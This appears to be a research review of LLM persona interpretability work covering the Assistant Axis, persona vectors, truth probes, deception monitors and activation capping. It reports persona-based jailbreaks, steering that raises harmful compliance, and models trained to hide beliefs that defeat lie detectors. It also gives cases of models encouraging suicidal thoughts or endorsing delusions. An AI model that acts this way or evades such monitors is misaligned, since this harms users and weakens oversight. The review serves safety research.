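The pattern therefore exists in all three families, although it is clearly weaker in Llama. The cause is less clear. The models may learn a somewhat different Assistant in each language, or they may be worse at role-playing in some languages. Qwen fully adopted the role in 82% of its answers in the best-resourced languages but in only 38% in the least-resourced ones.

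The pattern still holds when Yoo and colleagues skip the filter and keep all the answers. But some of those answers stay close to the Assistant, and including them would itself shorten the axis in languages where they are common.

They also compared the default Assistant's activations across languages, which requires no role-play, and found a similar relationship with web share. But an average of Swahili answers includes all the differences between Swahili and English text, and this comparison has no second average that could be subtracted to remove them.

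Tokenisation may account for part of the result. Models split text in rarer languages into more, shorter tokens, and the number of tokens per character correlated at −0.875 with the cosine, slightly more strongly than web share did. When Yoo and colleagues included both in a regression, web share had a coefficient of 0.485 and tokenisation −0.429. Tokenisation did not explain the length of the axis once they controlled for web share. No human speakers checked the translations, which adds further uncertainty.

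The axes point in different directions, but most seem to have related content. Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a direction makes a model more disposed to say. In 26 of the 31 languages, the first word for the Assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies". In four others it was "activities", "actions" or "subsidies". The readings for the opposite end were much noisier and included Chinese words for "eternal" and German sexual vocabulary.

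The remaining language, Chinese, is an exception in other ways too. It has one of the largest shares of web pages in the study, yet its axis has a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one. Its mean cosine with the other 29 non-English axes is 0.509, compared with 0.785 among those 29. But the Chinese axis is the longest of all, and its default Assistant lies closer to the English Assistant end than that of any other non-English language.

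Poor coverage of Chinese in the training data is unlikely to explain the difference between languages, since Qwen 3 comes from a Chinese company. Yoo and colleagues suggest that rule-following may be a larger part of the Assistant in Chinese, because Qwen 3 models refuse or give false answers to some politically sensitive questions in Chinese. The Jacobian lens results give this idea some support, since "adherence" is among the words at the Assistant end of the Chinese axis. But Yoo and colleagues did not test the idea by changing the training, and other differences between Chinese and English post-training data could have the same effect.

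### English settings and English directions in other languages

Numerical settings can fail to transfer between languages, even within one model. Activation capping keeps a model in character by raising an activation's projection on the Assistant Axis whenever it falls below a set minimum. Lu and colleagues chose this minimum for Qwen using English answers. Yoo and colleagues found that the average default Assistant activation was above the minimum in English and below it in all 30 other languages. Capping with the English settings would therefore tend to alter ordinary replies in every language except English, most of all in those with the least text online. This inference from the activations does not show how much worse the altered replies would be.

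Steering carried over much better. Yoo and colleagues combined a prompt that assigns an amoral persona with 315 unsafe requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, Qwen gave clear, useful help with harmful requests 51.1% of the time. Steering it strongly towards the Assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and steering it away raised it to 57.7%.

When steering away from the Assistant, using each language's own axis instead of the English one raised the harmful rate by 2.1 percentage points, a statistically significant but surprisingly small difference. The nine languages include Swahili and Chinese, whose axes point well away from the English one, so the result agrees with the earlier evidence that quite different vectors can produce similar behaviour. It also suggests that a developer could usefully steer a model with an axis that describes its Assistant poorly.

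### What role-play keeps of the Assistant

The Assistant Axis is a difference between averages, so it leaves out whatever the Assistant and the role-played characters have in common. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for this common part in Gemma 3 4B, a smaller and newer model than the Gemma that Lu and colleagues studied. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can record when each feature is active and steer the model along that feature's direction.

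The study compared three settings, in which the model answered as the Assistant, played another character (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy), or wrote a story. All 42,500 samples involved emotions, because the researchers expected emotional exchanges to bring out differences between speakers.

They read the features at the tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, and at the words "you" and "I". They then discarded features that were rare, that were about equally common in every setting, or that depended on the exact wording of the prompt. This left 108 features at layer 9 of the model's 34 layers, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. To find out what each feature did, they steered the model with it and had a judge model describe the changes across 72 outputs.

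Fifteen features made other speakers more like the Assistant. Six of these affected behaviour, for example by making a character offer help or reassurance. On average, the six were active in 82% of Assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples. One of them, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every character, including the dog. A feature for being a language model developed by Google was active in 11% to 68% of role-play samples, depending on the character. With one exception, the features for the Assistant's behaviour and identity were active in at most 2.2% of stories.

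Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own style and subject matter, while a character in a story lacks this core. The claim about role-played characters seems better supported than the claim about story characters. In two thirds of the samples, the Assistant and the role-played characters received the same emotional message, and only the system prompt differed. The story prompts only asked for a story, so there was no upset or delighted user to respond to. A feature for comforting the user might be inactive in stories just because the user didn't need comforting.

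The steering results partly address this objection. Five of the six behavioural features changed the Assistant and the role-played characters but not characters in stories. Steering with 50 random directions of similar strength per layer never produced the Assistant-like effects, so these effects were not just the result of disturbing the model.

Danilov and colleagues also found two features at layer 9 that separate the Assistant from both role-play and stories. They were active in only 7.7% and 4.3% of Assistant samples, but in every user-requested story and in more than 90% of samples for almost every role-played character. The exception was the teacher, whose manner was closest to the Assistant's and for whom the second feature was active in only 45% of samples. Strengthening these features made the writing more literary. Suppressing them brought back an Assistant that seemed to be trying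 to play a character from the outside. The researchers use the term "Immersive Simulation Mode" for the state in which the model writes from inside a character.

To connect this with the axis, they computed their own direction from the Assistant to the role-played characters in Gemma 3 4B. Strengthening the two features moved activations towards the characters, and suppressing them moved activations towards the Assistant. Both shifts were larger than expected from random features at a similar angle to the direction. So distance along an Assistant Axis may partly measure how immersed the model is in a character, and a model far from the Assistant end could still have many of the Assistant's features active.

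### The same features in a second family

Danilov and colleagues repeated the analysis in Llama 3.1 8B, using a separately trained set of autoencoders. Nine features for the Assistant's behaviour or identity were active in 74% of Assistant samples and 56% of role-play samples on average, and in at most 0.1% of stories. The Assistant again shared many features with the role-played characters at all three layers examined (45, 27 and 34), but almost none with the stories (0, 2 and 4).

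Features from separately trained dictionaries have no natural one-to-one match, so the researchers matched them by their effects and by when they were active. These matches support the claim that both models have the same kinds of features, but they are weaker evidence that the features are arranged the same way inside each model. Some details clearly differ. Llama's clearest immersion feature is a single feature at layer 15 of 32, whereas Gemma has a pair at layer 9 of 34. Both models are also much smaller than the ones Lu and colleagues studied, so the replication adds a second model family but no evidence from models closer in size to frontier systems.

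The two models also enter the immersive state differently. In Gemma, one of the two features was sometimes active while the model answered as the Assistant, most often when the user expressed stress (23% of samples) or anger (16%). Llama's feature was never active in the single-message Assistant samples.

In a small follow-up, Qwen-3.7 Max played the user in ten-turn conversations, 12 with emotional openings and 12 with neutral ones. In the emotional conversations, Gemma's feature was strongly active from the first reply, while Llama's started at zero and reached the average level for role-play by the fourth turn. The feature was almost inactive in both models during the neutral conversations.

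The researchers chose the emotional openings because they activated Gemma's feature, so the feature's early activation in Gemma is expected. That choice does not explain why Llama's feature activated later, because Llama's feature was inactive across the whole single-message dataset. Llama did not always behave strangely once its feature was active. For three of the emotional openings, it kept repeating safety refusals, which suggests that other mechanisms can mask or override the immersive state.

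## Trait directions across model families

The Assistant Axis tracks what kind of character a model is playing. Other directions track a single trait, such as sycophancy, that very different characters can share. Trait directions are easier to test than whole personas because a judge can score how strongly a reply shows one trait. Researchers have extracted trait directions from at least six model families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Apertus and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

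### The first persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Persona vectors* (2025), they focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). They also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both far smaller than the models in the Assistant Axis study. Their pipeline runs automatically once a user supplies a trait's name and a short description.

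To test whether the vectors predict behaviour, the researchers combined different questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They measured each activation's projection on the vector before the model began to reply, and found that it was higher when the reply went on to show the trait. The projection could not have reflected the reply's wording, because no reply existed yet, but it could have reflected the wording of the system prompt. Prompts that ask for flattery usually produce it, so any measure of how strongly a prompt asks for flattery will also predict the reply.

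Steering gave more direct evidence. Adding the evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent information.

The vectors also counteracted traits that models picked up as a side effect of training. The researchers fine-tuned models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to maths problems, and the models became more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. Subtracting the vectors afterwards reversed these changes but made the models less capable. Adding the vectors during fine-tuning limited the changes, with little or no loss on MMLU, a common benchmark of general knowledge. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, because if the researchers supply the shift towards evil themselves, the model no longer has to learn it to fit the data.

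The same measurements helped predict the effects of training data. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a large collection of real conversations with language models. Training on the samples from it that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector produced more sycophancy than training on random samples. The method also identified some samples that a judge model had not flagged.

### When ratings and decisions disagree

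In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B play economic games to test whether steering changes a model's decisions or only how it talks. They built an altruism vector from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas and added it at layer 20 of 28, multiplied by a strength β. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at β = 3, so the vector changed its decisions as well as its tone.

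Steering did not always change the ratings and the decisions by the same amount or in the same direction. In the Apology Game, where the model has previously cost the other player $100, raising β from 0 to 5 tripled the judge's altruism ratings but increased the compensation by only 50%. A forgiveness vector raised the forgiveness ratings in every game, but in several games it made the model's choices less forgiving. The judge rated the strongly steered model as highly forgiving when it talked about rebuilding confidence and cautiously entrusted about $30 to a partner who had betrayed it.

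Steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but stronger negative steering made it offer more in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions.

These results matter for any comparison between models that relies on a judge's ratings, because two models could receive the same ratings under steering while making quite different decisions. They do not, however, cover a new model family.

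### Fifty-three traits in two newer models

Zeng and colleagues extended the list to 53 traits and tested them in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen traits describe a clinician talking to a patient, 19 are generic (such as sarcasm), 8 describe an elementary-school teacher, and 9 describe an agent (a model that carries out tasks for a user). They sorted the traits by whether a model shows them without steering, shows them only when steered, or resists them.

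For each trait, the researchers steered the model at several layers with strengths from 0.5 to 2.5, and a judge scored the replies from 0 to 100. Let *B* be the average score without steering and Δ the average gain at strength 2.5. The labels are:

- Natural: *B* is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
- Steerable: *B* is below 70, Δ is at least 10, and the score tends to rise with the strength at one or more layers.
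- Intractable: *B* is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or the extraction produces no usable signal.

A trait that goes from 85 to 88 is natural, one that goes from 30 to 55 is steerable, and one that goes from 20 to 24 is intractable. The rules don't cover a trait that has a high baseline and gains more than 10 points. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b, for example, has a baseline of 76.0 and gains 10.3 points, and the researchers counted it as steerable.

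The table shows how many traits received each label, and the mean gain in points.

| Domain | Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Qwen3-8B | 6 | 10 | 1 | 18.4 |
| Clinician | gpt-oss-20b | 6 | 10 | 1 | 11.6 |
| Generic | Qwen3-8B | 3 | 16 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Generic | gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 7 | 4 | 11.3 |
| Elementary teaching | Qwen3-8B | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8.1 |
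| Elementary teaching | gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic | Qwen3-8B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Agentic | gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because they exclude evil, for which the model refused to produce positive examples. A model may still have a direction for a trait even when the standard method fails to extract one.

Fifteen of the 17 clinician traits have the same label in both models. The same six traits are natural in both: empathy, noticing strain in the relationship, emotional containment, owning mistakes, epistemic humility and trustworthiness. The two mismatches arise because each model has one intractable trait, and it is a different trait in each.

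A psychologist who had not seen the steering results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. All six natural traits were among the desirable seven, which would happen only about once in 1,800 times if six traits were picked at random. The seventh desirable trait, an exploratory stance, was steerable, and the psychologist had called it desirable only in moderation. None of the undesirable traits was natural in either model.

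Agreement on the agentic traits is complete but less informative. For example, almost any sensible answer to a question about how to proceed with a stalled task on a deadline would sound resourceful. A high baseline also leaves little room for steering to raise the score. The model only has to give a plan in a single reply, so it could count as naturally ethical or collaborative here and still behave differently over a long task with real tools.

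The two models differ most on the generic traits. Qwen3-8B has low baselines on most of them and is easy to steer. gpt-oss-20b shows more of the traits by default, and more of them resist steering. Steering can make both models more sycophantic, hyperbolic, sarcastic or impolite. Hyperbole increased the most in both, by 42.28 points in Qwen3-8B and 45.50 in gpt-oss-20b.

### What the audit suggests about post-training

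Zeng and colleagues interpret the natural traits as the ones that post-training cultivated. If so, Alibaba and OpenAI both trained their models to be considerate and competent, which would explain the agreement on clinician and agentic traits. OpenAI's training would also have pushed gpt-oss-20b more strongly toward some generic traits and away from others. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by comparing either model before and after post-training.

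Comparing two models also cannot show which difference between them explains a difference in results. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b come from different families and differ in size, architecture, reasoning training and the rest of their post-training. The study therefore calls the contrast on generic traits exploratory. Findings that the two models share are better supported, since they hold despite these differences.

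Another difficulty is that gpt-oss-20b was also the judge. The comparison of its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's used replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it does not show whether gpt-oss-20b scores its own replies differently from Qwen's. If gpt-oss-20b rated its own style as more conscientious or agreeable, for example, some of its extra natural traits would come from the scoring.

The choice of cutoffs affects the results more than random noise does. For the 22 traits with complete records, scores at a given layer and strength had a standard deviation of about 15 points over roughly 200 replies, which gives a standard error of about one point if the replies are independent. Moving the cutoff for the required gain from 10 points to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to ten traits in a model, although Qwen3-8B remained more steerable on generic traits throughout.

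The study also lacks a control that steers with random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains could come from disturbing the model rather than from the trait direction. Disturbance alone seems unlikely to explain a 40-point rise in hyperbole, but it could matter for a trait that barely passes the cutoff.

Numerical settings differed between the models, with steering most often working best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. The audit did not compare how the trait vectors are arranged in each model, so it provides no evidence about whether the models share a structure. Lu and colleagues' comparison of trait loadings in Gemma, Qwen and Llama is more relevant to that question.

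Part of the audit could be run on a closed model, because the baseline score *B* requires only text. Zeng and colleagues found that *B* predicts most labels. Under their shortcut, a trait is natural if *B* is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to produce examples, and steerable otherwise. The shortcut matched the full procedure on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b, though some of this agreement is automatic because the labels are defined partly by *B*. For a closed model, the shortcut could establish which traits are present by default, but calling the rest steerable would mean extrapolating from two small models.

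The researchers also steered Qwen3-8B with two generic traits at once, but did not do this with gpt-oss-20b. In 40 of the 171 pairs, both traits came out more than 20 points weaker than when steered separately. All 40 pairs combined two steerable traits, such as anger and evil, and none included a natural trait. Qwen3-8B has 120 pairs of steerable generic traits and gpt-oss-20b has only 21, so if the pattern holds, far fewer pairs should weaken this way in gpt-oss-20b.

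### A correlation that replicates without its cause

Persona vectors have at least some causal effect, since adding them changes what a model writes. For other directions, such as those in research on role-play and truth, the evidence is only correlational, and a correlation can replicate in many models even if the direction plays no part in the behaviour.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a direction. Researchers train a truth probe on statements that they know to be true or false. A model can correctly state that the Earth orbits the Sun but deny it while playing Aristotle. In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to test whether such role-play changes only the model's output or also what it internally represents as true.

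*When role playing do models believe what they say*, a post on the same study, explains how the study separated a persona's beliefs from the truth. The study compared false statements that people in the persona's time believed with false statements on the same topics that the persona should reject. A probe that tracks only present-day truth should give both kinds a low reading. If the reading rises only for the first kind, the probe is tracking the persona's beliefs.

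Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In all four families, the truth probe's readings shifted with the persona. The share of false beliefs from 1500 that the models called true rose from 3–6% without the persona to 41–89% with it.

An obvious explanation is that the persona changes what the model represents as true, and the model answers accordingly. Ghosh tested this by removing the truth directions from the models' activations. The usual way to remove a unit-length direction *v* is to replace each activation *h* with *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩*v*, so that a probe along *v* gives the same output for every activation. If the explanation were right, the models should have largely stopped endorsing the falsehoods.

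Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%, so the models mostly continued to endorse the falsehoods as the scholar. For example, if a model endorsed 5% of the falsehoods normally and 65% as the scholar, the effect would be 60 percentage points, and a 13% reduction would still leave it endorsing about 57%.

Ghosh then tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

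In all four families, the persona correlates with the probe reading, but the truth direction contributes little to the answer. The persona probably affects the reading and the answer by largely separate routes. Agreement between probe readings across families is therefore not, by itself, strong evidence that the direction controls the answer.

Ghosh tested only linear probes and is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. The models may store the same information in several directions, in which case the others would still produce the answer after one was removed.

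The experiment also shows a limit of steering as evidence. Adding a vector can show that a direction changes behaviour, but testing whether the model ordinarily depends on that direction requires removing it. Most of the evidence for trait vectors comes from adding them. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing dependence when they subtracted vectors from fine-tuned models and the unwanted traits weakened, but subtracting a fixed amount can push a model towards the opposite trait as well as remove the original one.

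### Detecting deception and sycophancy

A probe that detects a behaviour without causing it can still be a useful monitor if it works on conversations unlike those in its training data. Probes often fail on such conversations. For example, one trained on lies about sales figures might learn to recognise talk of sales rather than lying. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to avoid such accidental cues by describing each activation only by its position along a few persona directions.

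The directions for deception were built by having Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. The characters answered ten questions about whether to leave out damaging information, and PCA was then run on the role vectors. The directions for sycophancy were built the same way, with five flattering characters and five blunt ones.

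In both cases, the first component separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones, with the default Assistant near the harmless group. This is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the characters to differ in this way. A harder test was whether the directions worked on ten existing datasets of deception and sycophancy that the researchers had not used to build them.

They did to some extent, even without further training. The researchers then trained probes on the first three persona components and compared them with probes trained on full activations. The persona probes did better for most pairs of different training and test datasets, but sometimes did worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

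The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Ordinary probes trained on one group worked well within that group but poorly on the other, and persona coordinates helped mainly with this transfer between groups. A set of directions that combined deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes trained on either behaviour detect the other.

Part of the improvement might have nothing to do with personas. The smallest training set has 84 examples, and each activation contains thousands of numbers, so a probe on the full activation can fit almost any labelling by chance. Reducing the activation to three numbers prevents much of this overfitting, whatever the numbers represent. Mahadik and Skapars therefore also compared their results with random directions and with the main components of the datasets, but the improvement they emphasise is over full activations. Some test sets are also very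 small, the smallest with 22 examples.

The evidence that the result carries over to a larger model is weak. Mahadik and Skapars describe their tests on Llama 3-8B as a replication in which each model generated its own answers, but in an appendix they write that they used the 3B model's answers to construct the 8B model's persona directions. If the appendix is right, the 8B tests do not show that the larger model's own role-play would yield equally useful directions. Both models are also from the Llama family, so the study provides no evidence about other families.

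*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that vectors for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differ depending on the persona the model has adopted when researchers extract them. These differences correspond to differences in how well steering and probes work. A probe built from the default Assistant's answers might therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from that persona, which is when a monitor would be most useful.

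*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on a much wider range of models, 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors were two activation probes, a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities, and a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. This is encouraging for frontier systems, at least for prompted lies.

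The researchers also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The activation probes and the output-probability classifier performed much worse on these models. Only the judge still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (chance is 0.5). This figure overstates the judge's performance, because the researchers had used the models' written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

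## Persona drift and activation capping

Researchers can use a role prompt to deliberately move a model away from its Assistant character. Lu and colleagues also tested whether ordinary conversations can have the same effect, which they call persona drift. Conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved Gemma, Qwen and Llama away from the Assistant end of the axis. To try to prevent drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which made harmful answers less common in Qwen and Llama.

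### Simulated conversations in four domains

The experiment covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain, the researchers wrote five user profiles, such as a graduate student struggling with perfectionism, and had Kimi K2 write 20 topics for each profile. This gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the user. The target model had no system prompt.

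At each turn, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all the conversations that had lasted that long and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis. The models mostly stayed in the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing conversations, but ended up much further from the Assistant in therapy and philosophy conversations. This happened in all three target models, whichever model played the user.

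Llama drifted furthest in philosophy conversations, while Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because some users asked for particular creative voices.

The simulated users may have pushed harder than real people would. The researchers told them to imitate a person seeking help, but gave the purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. The researchers read the transcripts to check that they seemed natural. Three different models played the user, so one model's quirks are unlikely to have caused the result, but all three had the same instructions.

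Simulated users can drift too. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) measured how strongly a simulator's activations matched a "user" direction in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. The match weakened over the conversations under all four types of prompt tested. If the same happened in the drift experiment, the simulated users were least like real users in the later turns, where the target models had drifted furthest.

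### How much the latest message explains

Much of a model's movement away from the Assistant may be a response to what the user has just written. The word "drift" suggests instead that small shifts add up over a conversation, and Anthropic's summary of the work describes models that "steadily drift away" from the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per target model into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used linear regression on these embeddings to predict the position of the model's next reply on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

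Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept models near the Assistant end. Models moved away from it when users disclosed emotional distress, asked for a specific literary voice, or pressed the model to describe its inner experience.

A model that reacted only to the latest message could produce both R² figures. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variance in position and the rest is independent noise. If *ρ* is the correlation between the effects of successive messages, the latest message explains this share of the variance in the change:

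R² = 0.65(1 − *ρ*)² / (2 − 1.3*ρ*)

R² is about 0.33 if successive messages are unrelated (*ρ* = 0). But successive messages in a conversation tend to be similar, and a message much like the previous one predicts little of the change. At *ρ* = 0.56, R² falls to about 0.10, the observed value.

However, the figures do not rule out accumulation. The regression pooled all four domains, and an embedding easily distinguishes a coding question from a confession of loneliness. If therapy conversations have low positions for any reason, including their history, the embedding will predict those positions well. The user's messages also depend on the model's earlier replies. A better test would be to send the same message after different conversation histories.

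One case study fits the simpler explanation. Qwen's position dropped when the first message assigned it an unethical role, fell further when the user asked about the character's background, and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After enough explanations, Qwen was back in the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. In another conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of mind. While Qwen endorsed the belief, its position fell and stayed low, but the user also never changed the subject.

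Earlier research on persona drift mostly concerned characters assigned by a prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. They attributed the drift to the model paying less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grew longer. This effect would build up over time, but it cannot directly explain drift from the default Assistant in conversations that had no system prompt.

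### Position and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant matters for safety. They combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, which gave 1.21 million second answers per model. They compared the position of the first reply with the share of second answers that were harmful.

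The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often harmful answers followed. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance in the harmful rate. First replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often, so distance alone does not determine harm. Someone using the axis to monitor a model could therefore treat a position near the Assistant end as mildly reassuring, but would need more information to interpret a position far from it.

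This experiment also did not involve drift. The role prompt was still in the conversation when the model received the harmful question, so it could have caused both the distant position and the harmful answer. A model that reaches the same position after a long conversation about grief might behave differently. The evidence that drift itself leads to harm comes from a few case studies, including the conversation in which Llama encouraged suicidal thoughts.

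### How activation capping works

Unlike ordinary steering, activation capping changes an activation only if its projection on the Assistant Axis is below a set minimum, in which case it raises the projection to that minimum.

Let *h* be the activation, *v* the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ the minimum. We want to add some multiple *c* of *v* so that the projection is at least τ. Because ⟨*v*, *v*⟩ = 1,

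⟨*h* + *cv*, *v*⟩ = ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ + *c*

If the projection is below τ, the smallest sufficient *c* is τ − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩. Otherwise *c* is 0. In both cases *c* = −min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0), which gives the formula that Lu and colleagues use:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

For example, let *v* = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 3.2 and *h* = (1, 2). The projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is 1 below the minimum. The new activation is (1, 2) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 2.8), and its projection is 0.96 + 2.24 = 3.2, the minimum. The component perpendicular to the axis, along (−0.8, 0.6), stays at 0.4. An activation of (3, 3) has a projection of 4.2, so capping would not change it.

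### Choosing the minimum and the layers

The researchers chose τ from the projections of 912,000 answers per model, including default and role-played answers. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving ability, and was also close to the average projection of the default Assistant.

Anyone reusing this setting should check which end of the axis the percentiles start from. The Assistant lies near one end, so its average should be well above the 25th percentile if the percentiles start from the other. Lu and colleagues also call a cap at the 1st percentile stricter than one at the 25th, which would make sense if the percentiles started from the Assistant end.

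A minimum near the Assistant's average probably affects many ordinary answers too. If the projections of default answers are spread evenly around their average, about half of those answers will average below the minimum. Anthropic's description of capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour untouched may be true of the model's text, but probably not of its activations.

Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the researchers searched for a block of adjacent layers to cap together. They tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, at various depths. The best block had twice as many layers in Llama as in Qwen, but both began about 70% of the way through the model.

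With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary says "roughly 50%". Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly.

Cutting the harmful response rates that jailbreaks produced in the unsteered models by 60% would leave rates of 26% to 35%, still far above the rate for the same questions without a jailbreak. The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings using the same tests they used to report the results, which tends to make the settings look better than they are.

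The researchers then replayed their case-study conversations with activation capping. Qwen became more measured about AI consciousness, and both models encouraged isolated users to seek support from other people. But the replays reused the original user messages, so they do not show how a user would have reacted to the capped models' replies.

### Which results were repeated in which models

Lu and colleagues report the layer search and capping results only for Qwen and Llama. Steering towards the Assistant also reduced harmful answers in Gemma, so capping might work there too, but they report no test of it. The table lists the kinds of replication separately.

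| Claim | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: therapy and philosophy conversations move the model away from the Assistant | yes | yes | yes |
| Effect: capping reduces harmful answers | not reported | yes | yes |
| Settings: minimum | not reported | 25th percentile | 25th percentile |
| Settings: layers capped | not reported | 46 to 53 of 64 | 56 to 71 of 80 |

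The percentile carried over from one model to the other, but the researchers had to recompute τ from each model's activations and search for the layers separately. For a new model, these results suggest only where to start the search.

Capping along the first principal component reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, the default Assistant did not lie at one end of the first component. The researchers' advice to compute the axis by subtraction therefore matters even within one model family.

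The tests with the first component used a faster program for running the models, and the researchers found that this program consistently lowered scores by 2% to 3%. A small loss of ability in a replication might therefore come from the software rather than from capping.

### Costs that the benchmarks may miss

The four benchmarks do not test coding, tool use or whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested a different method of steering models while they run. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, but coding and tool-calling scores fell. At the default strength, the main versions of the method also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. Capping might not have these effects, but Lu and colleagues' benchmarks would probably not have revealed them.

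Language is another gap, since the minimum chosen for Qwen in English would alter ordinary replies in other languages.

Some evidence suggests that related steering methods remain effective over several turns in a newer model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B and the more recent Qwen3.6-27B against dishonesty over 5 turns and dismissiveness over 10. In both models, the targeted traits remained more stable with steering than without it. These experiments did not cap activations along the Assistant Axis, and their conversations were no longer than those in the original drift experiment.

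### Evidence from real sessions

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) tracked drift in 449 sessions of a voice assistant for the care of older adults. The paper defined drift as a departure from the session's intended function and found it in 455 of 4,338 assistant turns. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle. In physical wellness sessions, it rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth of the session to a peak of 38%. This looks more like drift that builds up over time, but the topics may also have changed during the sessions.

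Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, came closer to the missing test by asking the same questions after different histories. They collected 57 long sessions, mostly coding, between users and AI agents. At several points in each session, they copied the context and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language it liked best, so the original session stayed unchanged. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length.

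A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual Assistant manner. An answer that denied having preferences could score 3, while one that enthusiastically chose Python could score 0. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless text minus the average score after the real session, so a positive gap indicates drift.

On one representative session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. This need not contradict the earlier finding that coding keeps models near the Assistant end, because the two studies tested different situations. Lu and colleagues measured activations while models helped with code, whereas Ding and colleagues stopped the coding and asked the models about themselves. Choosing a favourite language is also a much milder departure than encouraging a delusion.

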